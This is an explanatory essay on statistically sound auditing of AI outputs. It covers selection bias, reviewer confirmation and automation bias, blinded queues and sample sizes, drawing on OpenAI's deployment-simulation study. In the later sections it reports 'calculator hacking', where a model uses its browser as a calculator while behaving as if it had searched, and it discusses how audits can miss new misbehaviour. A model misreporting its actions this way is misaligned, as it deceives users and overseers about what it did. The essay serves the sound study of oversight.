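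The ordinary statistical corrections fail for defendants like these because they assume that every case has some real chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the law may make some offenders ineligible for bail, which gives them the inclusion probability of zero described in the previous section. The judge may also have noticed something in court that never entered the record. For this case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) only narrows the answer to a range. To get a single number, it has to assume that everyone had some chance of release and that release was unrelated to the outcome once the analyst accounts for the recorded facts. Methods that fill in the missing outcomes don't avoid the problem, since they all depend on assumptions that nobody can verify,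 according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026).

Someone auditing an output log is usually much better off. Nobody has read the company's 98,000 unflagged replies, but they still exist, and a reviewer could open any of them. The company would lose some of this advantage if the flag blocked replies before customers saw them. Reviewers could still judge the wording of a blocked reply, but they would never learn what the customer would have done with it.

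### When past finds direct the next search

The bias can also grow over time. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) studied systems that learn where to send police next from the crimes officers have discovered and recorded. They used a mathematical model to prove that such a system can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates are.

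Reviewers can create the same loop. Suppose, in another invented case, that 3% of billing replies and 2% of delivery replies fail. Reviewers read 500 replies a month, starting with 250 of each kind, and then divide each month's readings in proportion to the failures they found the month before. In the first month they find an average of 7.5 billing failures and 5 delivery failures, so in the second they read 300 billing replies and 200 delivery replies. Leaving chance aside, the ratio of billing to delivery readings grows by half every month, reaching 460 to 40 after six months and 496 to 4 after a year. With only 4 delivery readings a month, the reviewers would find about one delivery failure a year, although delivery replies still fail at two-thirds the rate of billing replies.

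Chance can also make the rule exclude a topic permanently. If the reviewers happened to find no delivery failures one month, they would read no delivery replies the next month, so they would find no delivery failures then or in any later month.

Ensign and colleagues found that outside reports, such as crimes reported by residents, weaken the loop but can't remove it, and they propose changing what the system learns from. In this example, reviewers can remedy the problem simply by dividing the number of failures they find in each category by the number of replies they read in it. This gives 3% and 2% on average every month, however they split their reading between the categories, as long as they draw at random within each category and never stop reading either one.

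### The Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, used a risk rule to help decide which students to check for misuse of the grant for those living away from home. The rule gave higher scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how the rule contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, even though none of these characteristics is based on ethnicity.

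Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that journalists found the student had a migration background in 98% of the court cases about reclaimed grants, and that students won one case in four. These figures are alarming, but they also come from a suspicion-based sample, because a student only reached court if DUO had made an accusation and the student had contested it. The figures therefore don't measure the share of checked students who had a migration background, or DUO's error rate.

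Better evidence required data on students whom DUO had not accused. Investigators first worked from students' last names. Statistics Netherlands then supplied figures on migration background, and the audit covered more than 250,000 students. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when their risk scores were low, which suggests that the scores do not fully explain the difference.

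After the journalists' findings, the education minister ordered DUO to select students only by random sample, "without any other search criteria", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*. He also called it worrying that nobody had evaluated the process for so long.

In an invented example, two groups each contain 10,000 students, and 4% of the students in each misuse the grant. Inspectors visit 1,000 students in the first group and find 40 cases, and visit 200 in the second and find 8. Anyone who compared only the number of cases would think that the first group misuses the grant five times as often. If the inspectors had also visited 500 random students from each group, they would have found about 20 cases in each, which would have shown that the rates were similar.

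### A rule that stops producing evidence

A selection rule can also start out well supported and then remove the means of checking it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes this for companies that test changes to an AI product offline before releasing them. The most reliable check on a change is an A/B test, in which random groups of users get the old and new versions. These tests are slow, so a company may set up a gate: it immediately releases changes that do very well on the offline test, drops those that do very badly, and runs A/B tests only on the rest.

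After that, the company measures real outcomes only for the middling changes. Schultzberg proves that the data from these A/B tests are compatible with any rate of harmful releases above the gate, from 0 to 100%. The second company, with its 39,900 wrong deadlines, is a small example of the same problem. Schultzberg contrasts this with selective labels, where a judge may act on information missing from the record. The gate acts only on a recorded score, so under his model the company can still use the middling changes to estimate how scores relate to outcomes. But it can't check whether that relationship holds for the changes it releases untested.

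He proposes sending a random share of the would-be releases to an A/B test anyway. He simulated a company that considers 150 changes per period and promises that at most 10% of its untested releases will be harmful. Partway through the simulation, very high offline scores stopped translating into real benefits. Without random audits, the company went on releasing about 19 changes per period, 31% of them harmful, and a statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When the company audited 40% of its would-be releases, the same kind of monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three and a half periods after the shift. Harmful releases after the shift fell from 59 per run to 23.

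Forty percent is a high audit rate, and Schultzberg leaves open what the best rate would be. The detection figures also depend on the kind of break he simulated, though his proof that the A/B tests alone cannot rule out harmful releases does not.

### Prompts chosen because they failed before

OpenAI's deployment simulation provides unusually direct evidence on curated sets. In the simulation, an unreleased model writes the next reply in randomly drawn past conversations. After release, the researchers used the same AI graders on real traffic to check the simulation's forecasts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026.

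They compared these forecasts with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a curated set of real prompts that had led models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content across three model changes, giving 27 cases in which a failure rate could rise or fall.

| Direction predicted correctly | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more (13 cases) | 12 | 7 |
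| Smaller changes (14 cases) | 8 | 9 |
| All 27 cases | 20 | 16 |

The simulation did much better than the curated set on large changes, which matter most for a release decision. On small changes, the curated set got one more right. Three of the curated set's six misses on large changes were ties in the extremism category, where no model failed on any of the curated prompts. Real failures in that category rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies after one release, but the curated set showed no change.

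The failure rates in the curated set were also a poor guide to which problems were common. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the violence prompts and 6.7% of the sexual-content prompts, but in real traffic it produced disallowed sexual content more often than disallowed violence (110.2 versus 13.7 times per 100,000 replies). For non-violent wrongdoing, the curated failure rate dropped from 7.7% to zero between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the real rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

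Other results were less favourable to the simulation. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that it would beat a simple forecast that each failure would be as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Among the categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was closer in eight of 11.

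They had also registered a comparison of GPT-5.4 forecasts with estimates from the Challenging Prompts. At first, the simulation did better in eight of nine categories. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error that had put the Challenging Prompts at a disadvantage. Once they fixed it, the simulation did better in six of nine (p = 0.047), and they caution against treating this result as confirmatory.

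The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only about three. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, so random sampling was probably not the cause.

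It is also hard to credit random sampling with the successes, because the two methods differed in more than how OpenAI chose the prompts. The simulation used the same graders for its forecasts and for the later check, so some grading errors would have affected both alike. The researchers had to fit a line through just three earlier models to turn a curated score into a real-world rate. A clean test would use the same log, model, graders and number of prompts, and change only how the prompts are chosen. The results are consistent with the idea that choosing prompts for past failures distorts forecasts, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from that choice.

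### What targeted reading is for

Flagged outputs are still worth reading. If the invented company wants to find and help customers who received a bad reply, it should start with the flagged ones. Reading all 2,000 flagged replies would let it help 541 customers, compared with about 20 if it read 2,000 random replies. An engineer who wants to know what triggers the refund promises will learn far more from 135 examples than from three.

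A random draw of 500 flagged replies also estimates how often the flag is right, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. But the company should be careful about using the flag to judge whether a repair worked. If the number of flagged refund promises fell from 540 to 100 after an update, the system might be making fewer promises, or it might be wording them in ways the flag doesn't recognise.

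Curated sets are most justified for failures that are both very rare and very serious. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends targeted tests for these failures and presents simulating deployment as a complement to them. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a random sample of a million. If it could kill someone, a tester should write prompts designed to provoke it, even though the results will not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

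## Confirmation bias in choosing and judging outputs

Even without a flag or curated set to guide her, a reviewer has expectations about what the system gets wrong, and these can narrow her search in much the same way. Confirmation bias, the preference for evidence that fits what one already believes, can affect which outputs she reads, how she judges ambiguous ones, and when she decides she has read enough. With random sampling, she no longer chooses which outputs to read, but she can still misjudge them or stop too early.

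### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to work it out. They wrote down further sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was that the numbers increase.

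Most students guessed something narrower, usually "increasing in steps of two", and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. Every set of that kind also fits the real rule, so they heard "yes" each time and grew sure of a wrong answer. Only six students were right at their first announcement. They had tried 8 sets on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried almost two sets that conflicted with their own stated reasons for every one that fitted, while the 22 tried about one conflicting set for every four that fitted.

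A reviewer who suspects the system mishandles refunds and reads only replies about refunds is in the same position as Wason's students. The failures she finds will seem to confirm her idea of what is wrong with the system, but she will miss any errors about deadlines. She also has nobody to correct her, whereas ten of the 22 students who were corrected got the rule right at their next attempt.

### What reading suspected outputs can reveal

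Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students were using a reasonable method that happened to fail on their task. The method, which they call *positive testing*, is to check the cases where you expect to find what you are looking for. Whether it can expose a mistake depends on how the set of cases where you expect to find it overlaps with the set where it actually occurs.

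The table applies this to the company's log, using invented figures. Each row shows a different belief about which replies are the failures. In the last row, we assume that 30,000 replies mention a refund or a date and that all 1,000 failures are among them.

| Suspected set | Relation to the true failures | Mistakes that reading suspected replies can reveal | Mistakes it can never reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
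| The 600 unauthorised refund promises | Lies inside | None, since every reading confirms the belief | 400 wrong deadlines |
| The 2,000 flagged replies | Overlaps | 1,459 acceptable replies | 459 unflagged failures |
| The 30,000 replies that mention a refund or a date | Contains | 29,000 acceptable replies | None, since there are no failures elsewhere |

The reviewer can't tell which row she is in from the suspected replies alone. If her suspicion is too narrow, as in the first row, every suspected reply she reads confirms it, just as it would if the suspicion were exactly right. If it is too broad, as in the last row, only the suspected replies can show her that, and reading any others would waste her time.

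Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of reading is more likely to prove a suspicion wrong. Let h be the share of outputs under suspicion and t the share that really fail. Let a be the share of suspected outputs that turn out to be acceptable, and m the share of unsuspected outputs that turn out to be failures. Then

a = 1 − t/h + m(1 − h)/h

If the suspected set is about as large as the true one, so that h = t, this reduces to a = m(1 − t)/t, so a is much larger than m when failures are rare. For the company's flag, h is 2%, t is 1% and m is 0.47%, which makes a 73%. Checking a flagged reply will therefore reveal an error by the flag about three times in four, while checking an unflagged one will do so fewer than one time in 200. This is why Klayman and Ha consider positive testing a sensible default for rare things.

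However, reading flagged replies exposes different mistakes from reading unflagged ones. An acceptable reply among the flagged ones shows that the flag is too broad, but finding more of these can't show that it is also too narrow. Klayman and Ha make the same distinction with a personnel director, who mostly worries about hiring incompetent people, and a doctor treating a serious contagious disease, who mostly worries about cases the test missed. An audit for unanticipated failures is much closer to the doctor's problem.

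They describe another kind of positive test, which does expose misses. It starts from known failures and checks whether the suspicion covers them. In the company's log, 46% of failures are unflagged, so nearly half of these checks would reveal a gap. But the reviewers need failures that they found without using the flag, or the flag will pass every check because of verification bias.

Changing the wording of a task can also help. Klayman and Ha report an experiment by Tweney and colleagues, who ran Wason's task but called each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying that it did or didn't fit. Participants still tried sets they expected to fit, but they now had two rules to test this way and did much better. An audit could apply this idea by giving reviewers a description of an acceptable reply and asking them to check it against replies they expect to pass.

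### Judging under suggestion

A reviewer's verdict on an output can depend on what she has heard about it. For example, the reply "We will sort out your refund by Friday" looks like a promise when it is labelled "possible refund promise". Without the label, a reviewer might pass it as a politeness or ask whether Friday is correct.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested this on five fingerprint examiners with 17 years' experience on average. For each examiner, they found a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague then gave the examiner the same pair, saying it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombing, and asked for a judgement based on the prints alone. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point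 that year but didn't know this was the test. Four of the five changed their verdict. Three now said the prints definitely didn't match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Five examiners is a very small sample, and the story was an unusually strong hint. None of them judged an old pair again without hearing the story, so ordinary inconsistency might explain some of the changes. However, two other examiners who heard no story confirmed all five matches. In the group's earlier experiments with students, an emotional context affected judgements only when the prints were unclear.

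Context doesn't always push people towards a mistake. *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) found that context made fingerprint specialists more reluctant to declare a match and had a stronger effect on laypeople. So in an audit, a failure rate based on outputs with warnings attached could be too low or too high.

An AI's suggestions can greatly affect people's judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

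Training may not stop people from accepting an automated system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's diagnoses. Those given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3%.

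AI advice can still be useful overall. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, even a mediocre AI would help on average. But the average is a poor guide in a search for unanticipated failures, because existing labels tend to get those outputs wrong. For example, the company's flag misses 399 of the 400 wrong deadlines.

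### Reviewing outputs that an AI has already labelled

Recent experiments come closer to an output audit. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied how people review AI-generated video ads when AI judges list possible problems in each scene. On 60 ads with 280 scenes, the majority of reviewers who saw these findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One of them had also reviewed the ads with the findings, and marked 57% of scenes that time, compared with 19% without them.

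Reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings, but only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. It isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth, because the 60 ads probably came from a batch with more defects than that set. Reviewers also didn't accept everything, since they rejected 153 of the 187 pronunciation flags.

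The findings may also have drawn attention away from other problems. Among scenes that more than one person reviewed, 26 of the 29 product problems that the judge had missed were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. Some of those 26 may have been reviewer mistakes, but others could easily have been real problems.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to assign themes to quotes from community conversations. Five people tagged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without help, the majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's tags. When people were shown those tags as suggestions, the majority agreed with 81 to 87% of them. With the suggestions, people were no faster but felt more confident.

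The suggestions also changed how common each theme appeared to be. People who worked unaided applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotes, while people who saw the suggestions applied it to 19. If the company had a model pre-label its replies, its estimate for each type of failure could likewise drift towards the model's own rate. The company would also overestimate how accurately the model labels replies. GPT-4 scored 0.47 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure against the unaided tags, and 0.79 against tags from people who had seen its suggestions. Deciding which themes fit a quote is quite subjective, so the effect may be smaller for errors that reviewers can look up.

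In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports along with emissions figures that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether each figure was correct. Half of the participants had to correct any figure they rejected. This group rejected fewer figures than the rest, so it missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor a run of errors at the start made a clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors.

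The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. All participants saw the AI's figures, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of these errors they would have caught without them. The result is still worrying for the invented company, because a wrong deadline looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the right one.

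### Blinded and mixed queues

The obvious remedy is to hide from reviewers why each output is in the queue. The company could shuffle 250 flagged replies with 250 random ones and keep a separate record of where each came from, which it needs for its estimates. On average, about 68 of the flagged replies and two or three of the random ones would be failures, so reviewers who knew which replies were random might well hurry through them.

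*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used a blinded queue to check whether a change to an AI agent had reduced its failures. An independent annotator judged 60 runs in shuffled order without knowing which came from the changed agent. The annotator's verdicts showed an 81% drop in the need for human intervention, close to the 87% drop that an automated overseer had reported on the same runs. The annotator had mistyped three verdicts, and correcting them raised the measured agreement with the overseer from 0.79 to 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers should therefore be able to correct typing errors, as long as the record keeps both the original and corrected verdicts.

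None of these experiments tests a mixed queue by itself. The reasons to use one are that there is evidence that context changes verdicts, and that mixing takes almost no extra effort. A mixed queue works imperfectly when reviewers can tell from an output why it was selected. Wording about refunds triggers the company's flag, so an experienced reviewer could guess where many of the replies came from.

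### Judging first and writing notes

Hiding an AI's findings completely can waste good information. A compromise is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this with student teachers, who chose a plan and a reason for each of 12 classroom scenarios. When the AI's advice was wrong, those who answered first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was right, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, and the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy from answering first.

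Making a judgment before seeing an AI's advice doesn't always help. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted an answer they had already given. They usually kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong, but they also kept a wrong answer in 41% of the cases where correct advice contradicted them. Overall, their performance did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice in the usual way.

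Showing the label only after the reviewer has recorded her judgment still helps an audit, because the label can't have influenced what she recorded. The label can then help her notice what she missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts in several languages, revealed the model's answers only after annotators had given theirs, and the model sometimes found examples that people had overlooked.

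A checklist can bias reviewers even without an AI, because it leads them to expect certain failures. Reviewers can guard against this by writing a sentence or two, before using it, about what the reply tells the customer and whether anything seems wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) presents a tool built on a similar principle, in which people decide what information matters and the AI only checks whether the outputs contain it. The tool is a prototype, so the evidence for it is weaker than the argument. In an audit, reviewers should also write their notes before they make or see any list of what matters, or they may again look only for what they expected.

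Once the notes are done, reviewers should still answer every question on the checklist. Agarwaal and colleagues found that people reported a problem with the script in 88 reviews, but the AI judge had flagged none in 60 of them. If the form had skipped the script question whenever the judge flagged no problem, those 60 reviews would not have included it. The form should also make passing an output about as much work as failing it, given how Beck's participants responded to extra work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement.

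### Deciding when to stop

Suppose a reviewer reads random replies until she finds one refund promise, then stops because she believes she has found the problem. She reads 167 replies on average, and 60% of the time she stops before finding a wrong deadline. If she had read all 500, she would have missed the wrong deadlines only 13% of the time.

Her estimate would also be too high. If she divides her one find by the number of replies she read, her estimate of the refund problem will average about 3.1%, five times the true rate of 0.6%. When she finds a refund promise early, she gets a very high estimate and never reads the acceptable replies that would have lowered it.

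The company can prevent both problems by deciding how many replies to read, and how to draw them, before anyone opens one. Some rules for stopping early still give a valid estimate, but the company has to choose the rule beforehand.

A reviewer's attention may also fade over a long session. Without AI findings on screen, the reviewer who saw the ads both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings on screen, the same reviewer marked between 50% and 61% throughout. This is only one person, but it suggests that unaided reviewers should work in short sessions. Shuffling the outputs would also prevent tiredness from affecting the review of one kind of output more than another.

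### A second reader

If two reviewers each catch 60% of the wrong deadlines they see, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. If the second reviewer just endorses the first one's verdict, the company pays for two readings and still catches only 60% of the errors. Dror and colleagues note that several fingerprint experts confirmed the FBI's mistaken match in the Madrid case, and an innocent man was arrested.

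The second reader, whether a person or an AI, should therefore not see the first verdict. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI help with diagnosis, researchers instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer. The transcripts suggested that the clinician's answer influenced the analysis anyway. Leaving the first verdict out of the AI's input is safer than relying on such an instruction.

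High agreement between readers is weak evidence if they have all seen the same label. In Schroeder's experiment, all five people agreed with 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided, and with 38% when the screen highlighted those tags in advance. Reading every output twice would halve the number the company can cover, so it might instead give a blind second reading to 50 of its 500 replies, chosen at random. These should include replies that the first reviewer passed, because any failure the reviewer missed will be among the passed replies.

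### Are experienced reviewers' hunches a bias?

An experienced reviewer could object that her hunches are knowledge, since she has read thousands of replies and may notice signs of trouble that nobody has managed to turn into a flag. Klayman and Ha's analysis partly supports her, because looking for a rare thing where one expects to find it is often efficient. She might well find the deadline problem before it turns up in a random sample.

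Experience does not make her immune to suggestion, as the radiologists showed, but she may still be good at picking out bad replies. The company cannot tell from her picks alone. It also needs to know how often randomly chosen replies fail. Suppose 12 of the 100 replies she picks are failures. Her hunches are very good if 1% of random replies fail, but worthless if 12% do.

The company can also use random reads to find out what she overlooks. At 500 random replies a month, it would find about 60 failures in a year. It could mix these with acceptable replies, show her only the customers' opening messages, and ask which ones she would have chosen to read. If she picked 15 of the 60, she would catch about a quarter of the failures by following her hunches, give or take six percentage points. The company could then check whether any of the 15 involved wrong deadlines.

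Without such a test, experience can make a reviewer more confident without making her better. Klayman and Ha describe a university admissions panel that tracks the students it admits but never learns how the rejected ones would have done. If most admitted students do well, the panel will trust its judgement more each year, even if the rejected applicants would have done just as well. A reviewer who reads only the outputs she has a hunch about gets the same one-sided feedback.

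## How many outputs it takes to meet an unexpected failure

Even an experienced reviewer has no hunches about a failure that nobody has thought of, but she can work out how many random outputs she must read to have a good chance of coming across it. That number depends mostly on how common the failure is.

### The chance of drawing an example

If a share p of all outputs has a particular failure, a randomly drawn output is free of it with probability 1 − p. A whole sample of n outputs is free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample includes at least one example is

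1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how many random outputs reviewers need to read for this chance to reach various levels. The last column gives the chance for the invented company, whose reviewers read 500 outputs a month.

| How common the failure is | 50% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance | Chance with 500 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 99% |
| 1 in 250 | 173 | 575 | 748 | 1,149 | 87% |
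| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 5% |

Wrong deadlines affect 1 in 250 of the company's replies, so the company would have a 95% chance of sampling at least one by about the middle of its second month. For a failure that affects 1 in 10,000 replies, or ten a month, reaching the same chance would take five years, and the system would probably have changed by then.

The size of the log hardly matters unless the sample takes up a large part of it. A company with ten million replies a month would also need to read about 748 random replies for a 95% chance of meeting a 1-in-250 failure. But if the invented company drew 29,956 replies from a single month's 100,000, its chance of including at least one of ten failures would be 97% instead of 95%.

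Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, make the same calculation for a different kind of audit. Their auditors would question staff at an AI company about research and coding projects that AI may have largely produced, to check that someone at the company understands the work. If a quarter of the projects would fail the audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent, which they may not be if one team is responsible for several projects.

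When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to use warning signs to choose what to audit. This makes sense for a known risk, but a company can't tell which warning signs would point to a failure it hasn't thought of.

### When a sample contains no failures

Reviewers who find no examples of a failure in n random outputs can also estimate an upper limit on its rate. If the failure occurs at rate p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

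In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that keyhole operations had caused no deaths or even no complications among their patients. They credit the formula to the statistician Hanley and give it for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

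If the invented company reads 500 replies and finds no wrong deadlines, the upper limit on the rate of this error is 0.6%, or 600 replies a month. The true number is 400, so the limit is correct, but a manager who concluded from the clean sample that the deadlines were fine would be badly wrong. The company will get a clean sample in about 13% of months.

The "95%" means that if the failure rate were above 3/n, the reviewers would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n.

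The upper limit isn't an estimate of the rate either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. Suppose the company checks 500 replies for ten types of failure and finds none. If it assumed 600 cases of each type, it might hire enough staff to correct 6,000 replies a month. But none of the 500 replies had any of the ten failures, so the upper limit for all ten combined is also 600. The paper recommends combining the data with everything else the analyst knows about the likely rate, and keeping track of the full range of uncertainty.

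### From a bad reply to a discovery

A failure in the sample is discovered only once the reviewer notices that the reply is wrong and somebody then realises that it belongs to a recurring kind of failure and isn't a one-off slip.

Suppose, for illustration, that the company's reviewers notice half of the wrong deadlines they read and suspect a recurring problem only after noticing two.

| What has to happen in 500 readings | Chance |
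|---|---|
| The sample contains at least one wrong deadline | 87% |
| The reviewers notice at least one | 63% |
| The reviewers notice at least two | 26% |

Overlooking half of the failures has the same effect as halving their rate. Reviewers who overlook half would have to read about 2,400 replies to have a 95% chance of noticing two examples, more than three times the 748 in the first table. However, as soon as a reviewer finds one example, the company can search the whole log for similar replies instead of waiting for a second to appear in the random sample.

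Sometimes each example looks harmless and only the pattern is a problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, though a single mention could be harmless or even charming. After GPT-5.1's release in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check, and they found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch.

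Even then the numbers didn't look alarming. OpenAI began to trace the cause only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. Two-thirds of the goblin mentions came from the 2.5% of responses that used an optional "Nerdy" personality. While training that personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors about creatures.

A reviewer judging these replies one at a time would probably have passed nearly all of them. To catch a pattern like this, reviewers should note anything odd, even in replies they pass. The company can then count how often the oddity appears in the whole log and compare that count with counts from earlier months or across groups of users.

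### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour

The *detectable rate* of a sample is the lowest failure rate at which the sample has a stated probability of including at least one failure. For 500 readings and a probability of 95%, it is about 0.6%. The wrong deadlines occur at a rate of 0.4%, so 500 readings have less than a 95% chance of including one.

OpenAI's researchers used a far larger sample, about 700,000 conversations from after GPT-5.4's release, for their preregistered hypothesis that the model's real traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour at or above about 0.003%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains how they chose this threshold. They assumed that their audit would find any new type of misbehaviour with at least ten examples in the sample, and that there would be at most ten new types. They accepted a 5% chance of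 missing at least one type, or 0.5% for each. The threshold is the rate at which a sample of 700,000 has a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than ten examples.

That rate is 2.86 per 100,000, at which the sample would contain 20 examples on average. The table shows how much each requirement adds.

| Requirement for a sample of 700,000 | Average number of examples needed | Detectable rate per 100,000 |
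|---|---|---|
| At least one example of one type, with a 5% risk of falling short | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| At least ten examples of one type, with a 5% risk of falling short | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| At least ten examples of each of ten types, with a 5% risk overall | 20.0 | 2.86 |

Most of the increase comes from requiring ten examples. Planning for ten types instead of one adds relatively little, but nobody can know beforehand how many new types there will be. With 100 unrelated types, all exactly at the threshold, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would yield fewer than ten examples.

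With a smaller sample, the same requirements can be met only for more common problems. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. With 54,000 tasks, the lowest detectable rate would be about 0.037%. With the invented company's 500 readings, it would be about 4%, so both of the company's problems would be too rare to meet the requirements.

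After GPT-5.4's release, the audit found no new type of misbehaviour. This rules out types above the threshold only if the audit has perfect recall, meaning that it never misses a type with ten or more examples.

The assumption is fairly mild if the audit's misses are independent and one recognised example is enough. An audit that recognised only 30% of examples would then have a 97% chance of recognising at least one of ten. But misses are often not independent. If an AI auditor sees nothing wrong with a behaviour the first time, it may well make the same mistake the tenth time. And if the audit had to recognise ten examples before reporting a type, but recognised only half of those sampled, it would miss a type that occurs at the threshold rate 46% of the time instead of 0.5%.

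The only direct evidence about recall comes from calculator hacking, in which a model passes off a calculation as a web search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 releases they studied. They later ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and report that it would have found the behaviour before release. They call this "limited positive evidence about sensitivity" because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour.

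Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was an easy case. OpenAI reports that it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the releases it studied. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies, so calculator hacking was presumably more common than that, at over 100 times the detectable rate. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain more than 600 examples, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit could recognise a type of failure with only ten. The researchers also already knew about the behaviour when they ran this test.

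OpenAI could run a harder test by leaving one of the 20 categories it already tracks out of the auditor's instructions and checking whether the audit still finds it. Four of these categories occurred in GPT-5.4's traffic at rates between 2.2 and 5.2 per 100,000, close to the threshold. The test would still be somewhat easier than real discovery, because an AI auditor can already recognize extremism or self-harm.

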